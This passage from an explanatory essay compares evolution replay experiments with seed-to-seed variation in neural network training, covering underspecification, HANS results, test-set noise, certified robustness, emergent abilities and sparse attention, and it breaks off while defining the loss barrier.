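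This design separates three influences. *Adaptation* is the change in the average over the second phase. *History* is the variation between groups with different founders, and *chance* is the variation among replicates with the same founder. The invented numbers below show the calculation for three founders with three replicates each.

| Founder | Fitness at the start | Fitness of replicates at the end | Cell size of replicates at the end |
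|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.16, 1.20, 1.24 | 1.06, 1.10, 1.14 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.18, 1.22, 1.26 | 1.16, 1.20, 1.24 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.20, 1.24, 1.28 | 1.26, 1.30, 1.34 |

Average fitness rises from 0.90 to 1.22, so adaptation contributes 0.32. Replicates of the same founder have a standard deviation of 0.04, so the variance due to chance is 0.04² = 0.0016. The averages for the three founders are 1.20, 1.22 and 1.24, with a variance of 0.0004. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.0016/3 ≈ 0.0005 among averages of three replicates, so no effect of history on fitness is detectable.

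Cell size has the same variance due to chance, but the founders' averages are 1.10, 1.20 and 1.30, with a variance of 0.01. Subtracting the 0.0005 expected from chance leaves 0.0095 for history. History accounts for 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0016), or about 86 percent, of the variance in cell size.

The experimenter could not have separated the effects of history from those of chance with only one replicate per founder. A laboratory that pretrains three language models and post-trains each once has the same problem, because any differences between the finished models could come from either stage.

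Results from real experiments differ on where history has a lasting effect. In *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013) took 60 lineages of a plant virus that had adapted to different hosts and passed each one through tobacco plants 15 times. By the end, a lineage's history no longer predicted how infectious or damaging the virus was in tobacco. The lineages' genes still reflected their history, since 68 of the 94 mutations from the earlier adaptation were still present.

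Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016), in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, found nearly the reverse. They kept 16 populations of *E. coli* on four foods for 1,000 generations, then moved them all to one new environment for another 1,000. Populations that had lived on acetate ended up fitter than those from two of the other foods, though some of these had been about equally fit when they were moved. Yet a population's past did not detectably affect which genes mutated in the second phase. This second result is less secure because they found only 31 new mutations, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

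The effects of past differences may also depend on how long ago they arose. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* describes an experiment with four wild strains of *E. coli*, each in its original form and in three versions, each with one added beneficial mutation. Three replicates of each of the 16 types evolved in each of four environments for 2,000 generations. Both the strain and the added mutation affected how fitness changed, but only the effects of the added mutation followed a predictable pattern.

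### Replays with evolving programs

Computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete can also evolve, and they are much easier to replay than bacteria. For *Replaying the Tape* (1998), Taylor and Hallam ran one such system 19 times from the same ancestors, changing only the random seed. They tracked twelve measures, including program length and copying speed.

On the measures that changed over time, each run differed significantly from roughly a third to a half of the others. But when Taylor and Hallam compared how much a measure changed from one sampling point to the next, they found almost no significant differences between runs. This suggested that all the runs behaved in much the same way and that small differences accumulated.

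They turned the result into a rule of thumb. If at least a third of runs differ significantly from a given run, the chance that one rerun looks the same is at most 2/3, and the chance that n reruns all do is at most (2/3)ⁿ. This bound falls below 5 percent at n = 8, or nine seeds including the original run.

Nine seeds are therefore enough to reveal variation only when it is common. An outcome with a probability of 1/12, the frequency of citrate-eating in Lenski's flasks, has only a 54 percent chance of appearing at least once in nine runs. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 35 runs. Taylor and Hallam expected the rule to suit similar artificial systems but doubted that their results revealed much about biological evolution. Their derivation does not show that nine is the right number for neural networks.

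In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) studied a rarer outcome. They evolved populations of 500 small programs for 200 generations to classify whole numbers as small, large or neither. A program's fitness was the percentage of training cases it got right. Of 1,000 populations, 529 got stuck at a best fitness of 75 percent and only three produced a perfect program.

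Ferguson and Lalejini then ran an analytic replay of each successful population. They repeated the original run with the same seed, which reproduced it exactly, and saved the whole population at every generation. They started 100 replays from each saved generation, each with a new seed. They used the share of replays that produced a perfect program to estimate the population's potential for success at that generation.

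In the first population, the best fitness rose from 48 to 75 percent at generation 28, but the potential for success barely changed. At generation 39, the potential jumped from 1 to 40 percent while the best fitness stayed at 75 percent. With 100 replays, the 40 percent estimate is uncertain by about ten points either way, far too little to explain the jump. The best fitness was therefore a poor guide to when the prospects improved. The perfect program appeared at generation 75.

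In one of the other two populations, potential rose from 5 to 62 percent in the same generation as a small gain in fitness. In the other, potential sometimes fell substantially, and the decisive rise came only in the generation that produced the perfect program. Because Ferguson and Lalejini replayed only populations that had succeeded, potential had to reach 100 percent eventually in all three, and the replays show when it rose.

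For experiments too large to replay from every generation, they recommend starting with widely spaced points and adding more wherever the potential changes sharply, although this can miss a rise that soon reverses. They also recommend giving every population the same total time, so a replay from generation 50 of a 200-generation run should last 150 generations. Blount's replays all lasted about 3,700 generations, which gave his early samples far less time to evolve the trait than the original population had. Their failure shows that they were not close to evolving it, but they might have done so with more time.

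A replay can show when a population's potential changed without showing why. If two mutations occurred in the critical generation, the experimenter can build populations with only one of them and replay those too. In the first population, the jump at generation 39 did not coincide with any mutation in the dominant line of descent, so the cause may have been elsewhere in the population.

### Where training differs from evolution

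These designs apply to neural networks more readily than the findings do. An evolving population contains many variants at once, and a useful one can vanish because a better one outcompetes it or because its few carriers miss the daily transfer. Leon and colleagues' explanation for the late arrival of citrate-eating depends on competition between variants. An ordinary training run has a single set of weights, so no other set can outcompete it. Learning one rule may still keep a network from learning another, as with colour and shape, but evidence about competing bacteria doesn't show how often this happens.

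Training also lacks heredity in the biological sense. A bacterium passes on a copy of its genes, usually with very few changes, so biologists could trace the citrate trait to one duplicated stretch of DNA. A training step typically adjusts a large share of the weights by small amounts. Even if replays showed that a network became likely to learn a skill between two checkpoints, there might be no single change that explains it.

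Researchers can copy a past state of a neural network more completely than a past state of a bacterial population. A frozen sample contains only part of the population, and Ferguson and Lalejini warn that restarting from partial samples can bias the results. A complete checkpoint stores the weights, the optimizer's running values, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator, so training can continue exactly as it did before, apart from rounding differences. A checkpoint with only the weights allows a much less exact replay. Researchers can also change one source of chance in training and hold the others fixed, which biologists cannot do with mutations in a flask.

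Restarting a network late in training raises a problem that restarting Lenski's bacteria does not, because many training recipes shrink the learning rate towards the end, so the last batches can move the weights only a little. If every late restart gives the same outcome, the network may have settled on it, or the steps may have become too small to change it. A larger learning rate would help to distinguish these explanations, but it would also change the recipe.

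Evolution and gradient descent differ most in how improvements arise. Mutations occur whether or not they help, and selection can only keep or discard what has already appeared. Ara-3 began eating citrate only after a particular duplication happened to occur. In training, the gradient points towards a lower loss at every step, so a network doesn't have to find each improvement by chance. The one-in-twelve frequency of citrate-eating therefore can't be used to estimate how often a skill will vary between seeds.

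Nevertheless, neither selection nor gradient descent favours a change for what it will make possible later, so a network could also become more or less likely to acquire a skill while its loss stays the same. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection in another respect, because the model has to produce a successful attempt before training can reward it. Training cannot reinforce a strategy that the model never produces, so whether a run happens to produce an improbable strategy early could matter a great deal.

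## Models with equal test scores that generalize differently

A parallel replay takes little compute when the networks are small, so researchers can compare a hundred runs where Lenski has twelve flasks. An early example used BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, which is small by current standards. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained copy of BERT in 100 separate runs, meaning that they trained it further on a single task. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small extra layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

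The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard in-distribution test.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the models HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shortcuts. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first often implies the second. For instance, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". A model can therefore score well by looking for shared words, without working out who did what to whom. HANS includes pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same.

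Accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent on pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped. The pattern was different for other kinds of sentences. In each example below, the first sentence does not imply the second.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
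| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the low averages suggest that most runs relied at least partly on the shortcut. The degree varied with the seed, except on passive sentences, where every run failed. A researcher who trained only one model might have reported either that BERT cannot tell a subject from an object or that it usually can.

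McCoy and colleagues conjectured that many points in the loss landscape fit the training data equally well. Later researchers examined this idea by testing whether models at such points lie in the same low-loss region. McCoy and colleagues also expected that repeating the pretraining would produce even more variation, since all 100 of their runs started from the same pretrained model.

### Underspecified recipes

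In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a machine-learning pipeline (the full procedure for training and validating a model) *underspecified* when it can return many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. For example, a pipeline for sorting red circles from blue squares is underspecified if some runs learn colour and others learn shape.

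Developers often blame a model's failures in use on a mismatch between the training data and the real world. Underspecification is a separate problem, in which the training recipe may be able to produce a model that would work in the new conditions, but developers can't identify that model using the held-out test.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training several models with the same pipeline, changing only the seed, and checking that they scored similarly on held-out data. They then compared the models on *stress tests*, which check a specific requirement that the standard test does not cover. HANS, for example, is a stress test for grammar. If the models' scores vary much more on the stress test than on the held-out data, the pipeline does not determine the behaviour being tested. D'Amour and colleagues applied this method to image recognition, medical imaging, language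 processing and predictions from health records.

A later vision study, *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023), has the same structure. It took networks that had already learned to match images with captions and trained them to say whether the two objects in a picture were identical. In one set-up, the training pictures showed only black squiggles, and the stress tests showed handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Median accuracy over five runs was between 96 and 100 percent on all three.

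One of the five runs, however, did substantially worse on all three tests. Two of five runs did so with a different architecture trained on handwritten characters. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the grouping of examples into batches was random. The weak runs didn't show in the medians, because the median of five runs stays the same no matter how badly the worst one does. Five runs are also too few to estimate how often this happens, since one weak run in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent.

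### Training data that support two grammatical rules

Researchers can also vary the training data and see how the spread between seeds changes. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) did this with small language models trained from scratch on artificial sentences. The main task was to turn a statement into a question, for example changing "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" to "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

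Two rules fit this example. A model can move the first auxiliary verb (here "does") to the front, which depends only on word order. Or it can move the main clause's auxiliary, which depends on the sentence's structure and is the correct rule in English. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the word-order rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the structural rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

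The training questions were all of the first kind, so both rules fitted them perfectly. The models also had to copy some statements word for word, and Qin and colleagues used these statements to influence which rule the models learned. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb, such as "that doesn't sing" after "the unicorn". Others had extra clauses only at the end. Neither kind changes the right answer to any training question, but a clause in the middle makes it harder to predict the next word from nearby words alone.

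Every model reached 100 percent on the in-distribution test. When the training data contained no statements with a clause in the middle, none of the 50 seeds learned the structural rule. When all the copied statements had one, most seeds learned the rule. With a mixture, the outcome varied from seed to seed, and some runs never settled.

Qin and colleagues measured a run's stability by testing it on the second kind of question every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the change in accuracy between consecutive tests. Whatever the mixture, every stable run ended at either 0 or 100 percent accuracy on these questions. When 10 percent of the copied statements had clauses only at the end, some stable runs ended at 0 percent and others at 100 percent. The unstable runs swung between high and low accuracy on these questions during training, while their in-distribution accuracy stayed constant.

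These swings make it harder to count outcomes across seeds. Two unstable runs can have very different final scores merely because training stopped at different points in their swings, so the runs may not differ in any lasting way. Qin and colleagues found two clear clusters only after setting such runs aside.

The variety of the data mattered too. When the copied statements with a clause in the middle had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, the models were stable but memorized those structures and could not apply the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the structural rule. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the variation between seeds by changing the data. However, the vocabulary had only 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to training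 on many tasks at once.

### How much of the spread is noise

Differences between runs on ordinary, in-distribution tests may mean much less. Keller Jordan argued in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that for fully trained image classifiers these differences are almost entirely noise. Because a test set is a finite sample, one network can by chance get more of the sampled images right than another without being more accurate on new images from the same source.

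Jordan checked this by scoring each network separately on the odd-numbered and even-numbered images among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. If some seeds produce better networks, those that do well on one half should also do well on the other. Across 60,000 runs of the full training schedule, the best and worst networks were 1.4 percentage points apart on the whole test set. But the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, and the top run on the one half did not beat the average on the other.

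Jordan's explanation is that the networks make *independent errors*, meaning that a run that gets one test image wrong is no more or less likely than other runs to get another wrong. It is as if each run tossed a separate coin for every image, weighted by the share of runs that get that image wrong. For one pair of images, 36.2 percent of runs got the first right and 60.7 percent got the second right. If errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 22.0 percent, should get both right, and 21.8 percent did.

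For a test set of n images, independence also predicts how much accuracy should vary between runs:

variance = (1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)].

For CIFAR-10, the predicted standard deviation is 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Jordan proved that subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance, with a tiny correction, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in the networks' accuracy on the distribution the test images come from. Here, the estimated standard deviation of that accuracy is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points.

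The result does not hold for every kind of training. When networks trained for only four passes through the data instead of 64, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the real one about 0.52, so some seeds did produce better networks. Raising the learning rate above its best value also increased the real differences between networks.

BERT-Large was another exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. For the smaller version, which McCoy and colleagues used, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the differences that would persist on new data was only 0.21. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Training BERT-Large several times and keeping the best model is therefore worthwhile, whereas most of the apparent gain from doing this with the smaller model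 would disappear on new data.

The last exception was test data that differ systematically from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated the real standard deviation of their accuracy on several test sets. It was 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet's own test images and 0.071 on a newer set of photographs meant to match them. On three such shifted sets it was between 0.179 and 0.257 points, and was highest for sketches. With that much variation, 50 runs will typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point.

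A network that did well on one kind of shifted data was not generally better on others. Accuracy on sketches was unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions. Sketch accuracy weakly predicted accuracy on a set of artistic renderings, accounting for only 14 percent of the variation, even though many of the renderings look like sketches. Choosing the seed that does best on one stress test may therefore not improve accuracy on another.

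### Testing the HANS results for noise

Jordan's formula also shows that noise cannot explain the spread on HANS. With an average accuracy of 19 percent on the swapped pairs, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most √(0.19 × 0.81/n), where n is the number of pairs. The observed standard deviation was 17 percentage points, which would require a test of about five pairs. HANS has far more, so the errors cannot have been independent. A model that got one swapped pair wrong tended to get others wrong too, as expected if the runs differed in how much they relied on shared words.

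Scores also vary far more between runs on HANS than on sketches, although both tests are out-of-distribution. This is probably because HANS separates two strategies that the training data barely distinguish, while sketches are harder to recognize for almost any network trained on photographs. Runs may differ little on an unfamiliar test set unless it tests behavior that training left undetermined.

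Jordan's main result makes the underspecification problem harder to solve with ordinary testing. If fully trained networks are almost equally accurate on the distribution their training data came from, a larger test set from that distribution will only confirm more precisely that their accuracies are almost equal.

### Certified robustness

Developers measure other properties besides accuracy on familiar data. For safety-critical uses, they may also want a proof that small disturbances to an input, such as sensor noise, cannot change a network's answer. Verification software tries to prove this for one image at a time. A network's *certified robustness* is the percentage of test images for which the software succeeds.

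Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 99.47 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. For each network, they then tried to prove on 100 images that changing every pixel by up to 0.007 could not alter the prediction. The share of images certified in this way averaged 54 percent, with a standard deviation of 29 points. For ten networks trained to spot frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 5 and 12 points, depending on how much the pixels were allowed to change.

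Le and Cao applied Jordan's split test to these results by comparing each network's score on the first 50 images with its score on the other 50. For the digit networks the correlation was at least 0.97, so some seeds did produce more robust networks. For the Mars networks it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Independent outcomes on 100 images can give a standard deviation of up to 5 points, which would account for most of the spread in the Mars networks at several settings but is far too small to explain a spread of 29 points.

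The contrast between stable accuracy and unstable robustness comes partly from the method. Le and Cao stopped training each digit network once its test accuracy reached 99.4 percent, which keeps the accuracies close together but lets the length of training vary. Certified robustness also drops steeply as the allowed change grows, from an average of 82 percent at 0.006 to 22 percent at 0.008, so a network that tolerates slightly smaller changes than another can score much lower at 0.007. The software spent at most five minutes on each image, so some of the uncertified images may have been safe but hard to prove safe.

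Even so, the spread matters for research that compares training methods. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points, and none gave a confidence interval. If seeds alone can change the score by that much, comparing one run of each method cannot show which is better. The spread matters less to a developer who wants to use one particular network, because a proof about that network holds even if networks trained from other seeds fail. Le and Cao object to picking the most robust seed because its advantage may not extend to other images. Their own results suggest that the advantage would extend to other images of digits but often not to other images of Mars.

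### Disagreement on individual cases

In the BERT experiment, pairs of the 100 models gave different labels to an average of 6.9 percent of the standard test examples. All 100 models were right on 66 percent of the examples and all were wrong on 5 percent. On the other 28 percent, some models were right and others were wrong, so the result for any of those examples could depend on the seed.

In image classification, the rate of disagreement is often close to the error rate, as it was for Summers and Dinneen's classifiers. A theorem by Jiang and colleagues explains this match, and Jordan gives a simplified proof of it. The theorem assumes that the runs, taken together, are *calibrated*, meaning that among the images that 70 percent of runs label "cat", 70 percent are cats, and likewise for every other percentage and class.

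Suppose there are only two labels, "cat" and "dog", and consider the images that 70 percent of runs call cats. A randomly chosen run is wrong if it says "dog" about a cat or "cat" about a dog, which has a probability of

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Two randomly chosen runs disagree if one says "cat" and the other says "dog", which also has a probability of 0.42. The error rate and the disagreement rate are equal for every group of images, so they are equal overall. A developer whose classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time could then expect another training run of the same recipe to give a different answer in about 5 percent of cases.

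The match between disagreement and error rates depends on calibration, which can fail. The BERT models were wrong on about 16 percent of examples but disagreed on only 6.9 percent, so they shared many of their mistakes. One reason may be that they all started from the same pretrained weights. Another may be that some examples had doubtful labels, so good models would all be marked wrong on them.

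Fixing the random seeds does little to prevent such disagreement. Jordan repeated an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which two runs shared every seed, but one had a single initial weight multiplied by 1.001. After a long training run, the two networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of test images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with different seeds. Varying only the initial weights, only the data order or only the augmentation produced about as much variation in accuracy as varying all three.

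In their same-different study, Tartaglini and colleagues concluded that the order of the training examples determines whether a network finds the solution that generalizes. Only the order varied between runs, so changing it was enough to change the outcome. But if their networks were as sensitive as Jordan's, any tiny disturbance might have changed it too, and the orders that led to runs that generalized poorly may not be special.

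## Skills that some runs acquire and others do not

Qin and colleagues' stable grammar models ended at either 0 or 100 percent on the revealing questions. If other skills are also all-or-nothing within a run, a developer who trains one model of each size may see a skill appear suddenly at a certain size even though only the chance of learning it has changed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose that this explains some of the sudden gains researchers have reported in larger language models.

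### The dispute over emergent abilities

A language model's loss usually falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computation, but its scores on particular tasks can jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

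Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that abilities can seem to emerge suddenly because of how they are scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q⁵. If q rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, accuracy goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent, which looks much more sudden. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the improvement became smooth. They also found that two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models cannot have them.

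Counting correct digits can understate an error. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Some jumps also remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model gave to the correct choice.

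The curves in this dispute usually plot one training run per size, so they cannot show whether performance would have jumped at the same point with another seed.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers and their width separately, and used 200 seeds at each size.

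None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. At many of the larger sizes, the runs formed a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. The average score rose more gradually, as did the share of runs with accuracy above 20 percent, the threshold Zhao and colleagues used for success.

The main exception came between two and three layers, where a cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the skill. This threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher who trained only one run per size could easily have placed it too high.

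They also trained models to count from one number to another, with 250 seeds per size. The training sequences had at most 30 numbers and the test sequences had 60. As the layers became wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose, because the share of runs that learned to count past the trained length fell before it recovered. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, which the averages alone would not show.

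Researchers often use the same seed number at every network size and join the results into a curve. In the counting experiment, the most extreme of the 250 curves were those for seed 93, which jumped suddenly, and seed 205, which was nearly straight. Because a seed number produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, each curve is only a series of independent draws, one from each size.

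### What an average hides

When runs either succeed or fail, their average score depends on the probability of success, p, and on the average score within each cluster:

mean = p × (success mean) + (1 − p) × (failure mean).

Suppose successful runs average 80 percent and failed runs 5 percent at every size, and p rises steadily with size. The values below are invented.

| Size | p | Mean score | Most common outcome | Chance that three seeds all fail |
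|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 12.5% | Failure | 73% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 27.5% | Failure | 34% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 50% | Success | 6% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 65% | Success | 1% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 76% | Success | 0.01% |

At size 2, the mean is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 5 = 27.5 percent, although hardly any run scores near that. The chance that three seeds all fail is 0.7³, or about 34 percent, and a researcher who saw this might conclude that models of size 2 cannot learn the skill. It would take nine seeds to bring the chance of that mistake below 5 percent.

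A researcher who trained one model per size would have a 65 percent chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success. The jump would most often fall between sizes 2 and 3, but could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. About a third of the time, the scores would rise and then drop, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is why some published curves zigzag.

### Whether the clusters come from the scoring

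The split of the addition runs into two groups could have been an artifact of measuring exact-match accuracy, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The runs still formed two clusters by this measure.

To test larger models without pretraining each one many times, the researchers started from two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training each whole model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They repeated this with 80 different reinitializations.

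When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 percent, the smaller models fell into two clusters, one still near zero and the other at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. At 20 percent or more, every run scored about 25 percent or higher. Every run of the larger model reached that level with the 10 percent mixture.

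The smaller model's runs at 10 percent also formed two clusters in their loss on the exam answers, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). Their loss on the training data had only one smooth peak. With the 5 percent mixture, the runs formed clusters in exam loss that were not visible in accuracy, because nearly all of them had accuracy close to zero.

These results are evidence against the view that sudden gains are only an artefact of scoring, and against treating the size at which one model succeeds as the size the skill requires. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation may still be right for many of the tasks they examined, since a harsh score can make a gradual improvement look sudden whether or not the seeds form clusters.

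The probability of success can also change abruptly. Zhao and colleagues repeated the question-formation experiment with 80 seeds per setting and varied what share of the copied statements encouraged the structural rule. When that share reached 10 percent, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80 percent, though some seeds still learned the word-order rule.

Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang of thousands of publicly ranked language models, which found no sharp jump in scores on any of 12 tests as models got larger. Individual runs could still show jumps, because an average over many models can rise gradually even if each model either has a skill or lacks it.

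### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a network when a skill appears. They used Pythia, a family of language models with many saved checkpoints, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

In one task, the prompt was a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, which the model had to supply. Baherwani and colleagues counted the skill as acquired if the correct digit was the model's most probable next token at the end of training. They then searched for the first checkpoint at which the correct digit was the most probable.

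All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes acquired the skill, but some smaller models never did. The successful runs acquired it at widely different times, and larger models did so earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct digit stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000 steps of training. Three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list, gave similar results.

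Each attention head in a transformer determines how much information to take from each earlier token. Before the jump in the copying task, the relevant heads spread their attention roughly evenly over the prompt. Afterwards, one head attended mainly to the previous token and another to the digit to copy.

To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the checkpoints just before and after it. For each head, they copied the attention pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They then copied the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, so the rest of the earlier network could already use the information once it came from the right tokens.

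However, the test makes the skill appear only one checkpoint earlier. It does not show that the skill was available much earlier, or explain why one seed led to the right patterns sooner than another.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains why such patterns can take a long time to appear and then appear suddenly. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 512 tokens, the one that matters gets about 0.2 percent of it. Attending more to that token lowers the loss very little until other weights have learned to use it, and those weights learn slowly because so little of the token's information reaches them. As they improve, attending to the token lowers the loss more, so attention to it grows and the weights learn faster. Doubling the input length roughly doubled the wait before the jump in the paper's simplified model, and multiplied it by about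 1.7 in a small transformer.

This feedback may also explain why the timing varies between seeds. As in the Pólya urn, a small early advantage can grow, so slightly better initial weights might make the jump happen much earlier. Zucchet and colleagues' simplified model does not test this idea, because it always starts from the same point.

Artificial tasks give stronger evidence that attention is the bottleneck, because the experimenter knows which inputs the network should attend to. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tasks, each of 16 output bits depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in sudden steps as the network found the right inputs for one output after another, in an order that varied across seeds. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bias towards the correct inputs, the network learned the whole task almost at once. Gopalani and Hu's earlier paper, *What Happens During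 the Loss Plateau?* (2025), found that intervening on attention changed how long the plateau lasted in small transformers.

Adding attention heads also improved learning in these tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so a network with more heads has more chances to find the right one. This could be why larger models acquire skills more reliably. But making a network larger does not always help, since adding layers made the networks worse at the 16-bit task.

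Baherwani and colleagues argue that the same mechanism explains why larger models succeeded more often in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but they did not test those models. The failures may also differ in kind. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition models until the models had mastered the training lengths, so a run that failed on longer numbers could gain little from further training. A Pythia model that cannot copy digits could still lower its training loss by learning to, and may just need more training. In that case, the share of successful runs depends partly on when training stops.

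### What remains unproved about large models

The 80 Qwen runs all started with the same pretrained weights outside the two replaced layers. They show that a damaged model may or may not recover a skill, and much of that skill was answering in the right format. Pretraining from scratch might produce more variation, because every layer would start differently, or less, because a full training corpus offers far more chances to learn the format than Zhao and colleagues' deliberately limited mixture.

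The Pythia experiments used models with fewer than a billion weights, simple skills and, in the main analysis, one prompt per skill. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model began to solve different copying prompts at different times. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore be specific to the prompt, just as one of Jordan's classifiers could do better than another on a particular image without being a better network. In the 410-million-weight models, different copying prompts shared an average of 6 of their 16 most important heads, nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but in one run the number was only two.

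The training data may also matter. *Physics of Language Models* suggests that models become more sensitive to chance when their data lack problems of intermediate difficulty. For example, a model trained on one-step and three-step reasoning problems but no two-step ones may learn to solve three-step problems in some runs but not others. A developer whose data included the intermediate problems might see fewer failed runs at the same model size.

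Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing only the initial weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9 percent on the standard version of MMLU, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The scores varied little because all ten models were still at chance level. Madaan and colleagues also trained one model with 13 billion weights for longer. Its accuracy and the probability it assigned to the correct answer both jumped at around 800 billion tokens. With only one run past the jump, they could not tell how much its timing varies between seeds, or whether some runs would miss it.

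## When in training the outcome is settled

Comparing finished runs can show that they ended differently, but not when they diverged. To find out when, researchers use analytic replays like Blount's. They copy a network partway through training, then train the copies separately.

### Branching a run

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for k steps and made two copies of each. They trained both copies to the end with different data orders and random augmentations. If the copies still ended in the same region of low loss, the first k steps had already determined that region.

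Two finished networks almost never have exactly the same weights, so "the same place" needs a definition. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the full lists of weights of the two networks. For any fraction α between 0 and 1, the mixture αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ is another network, on the straight line between them. The *loss barrier* measures how much worse these mixtures get:

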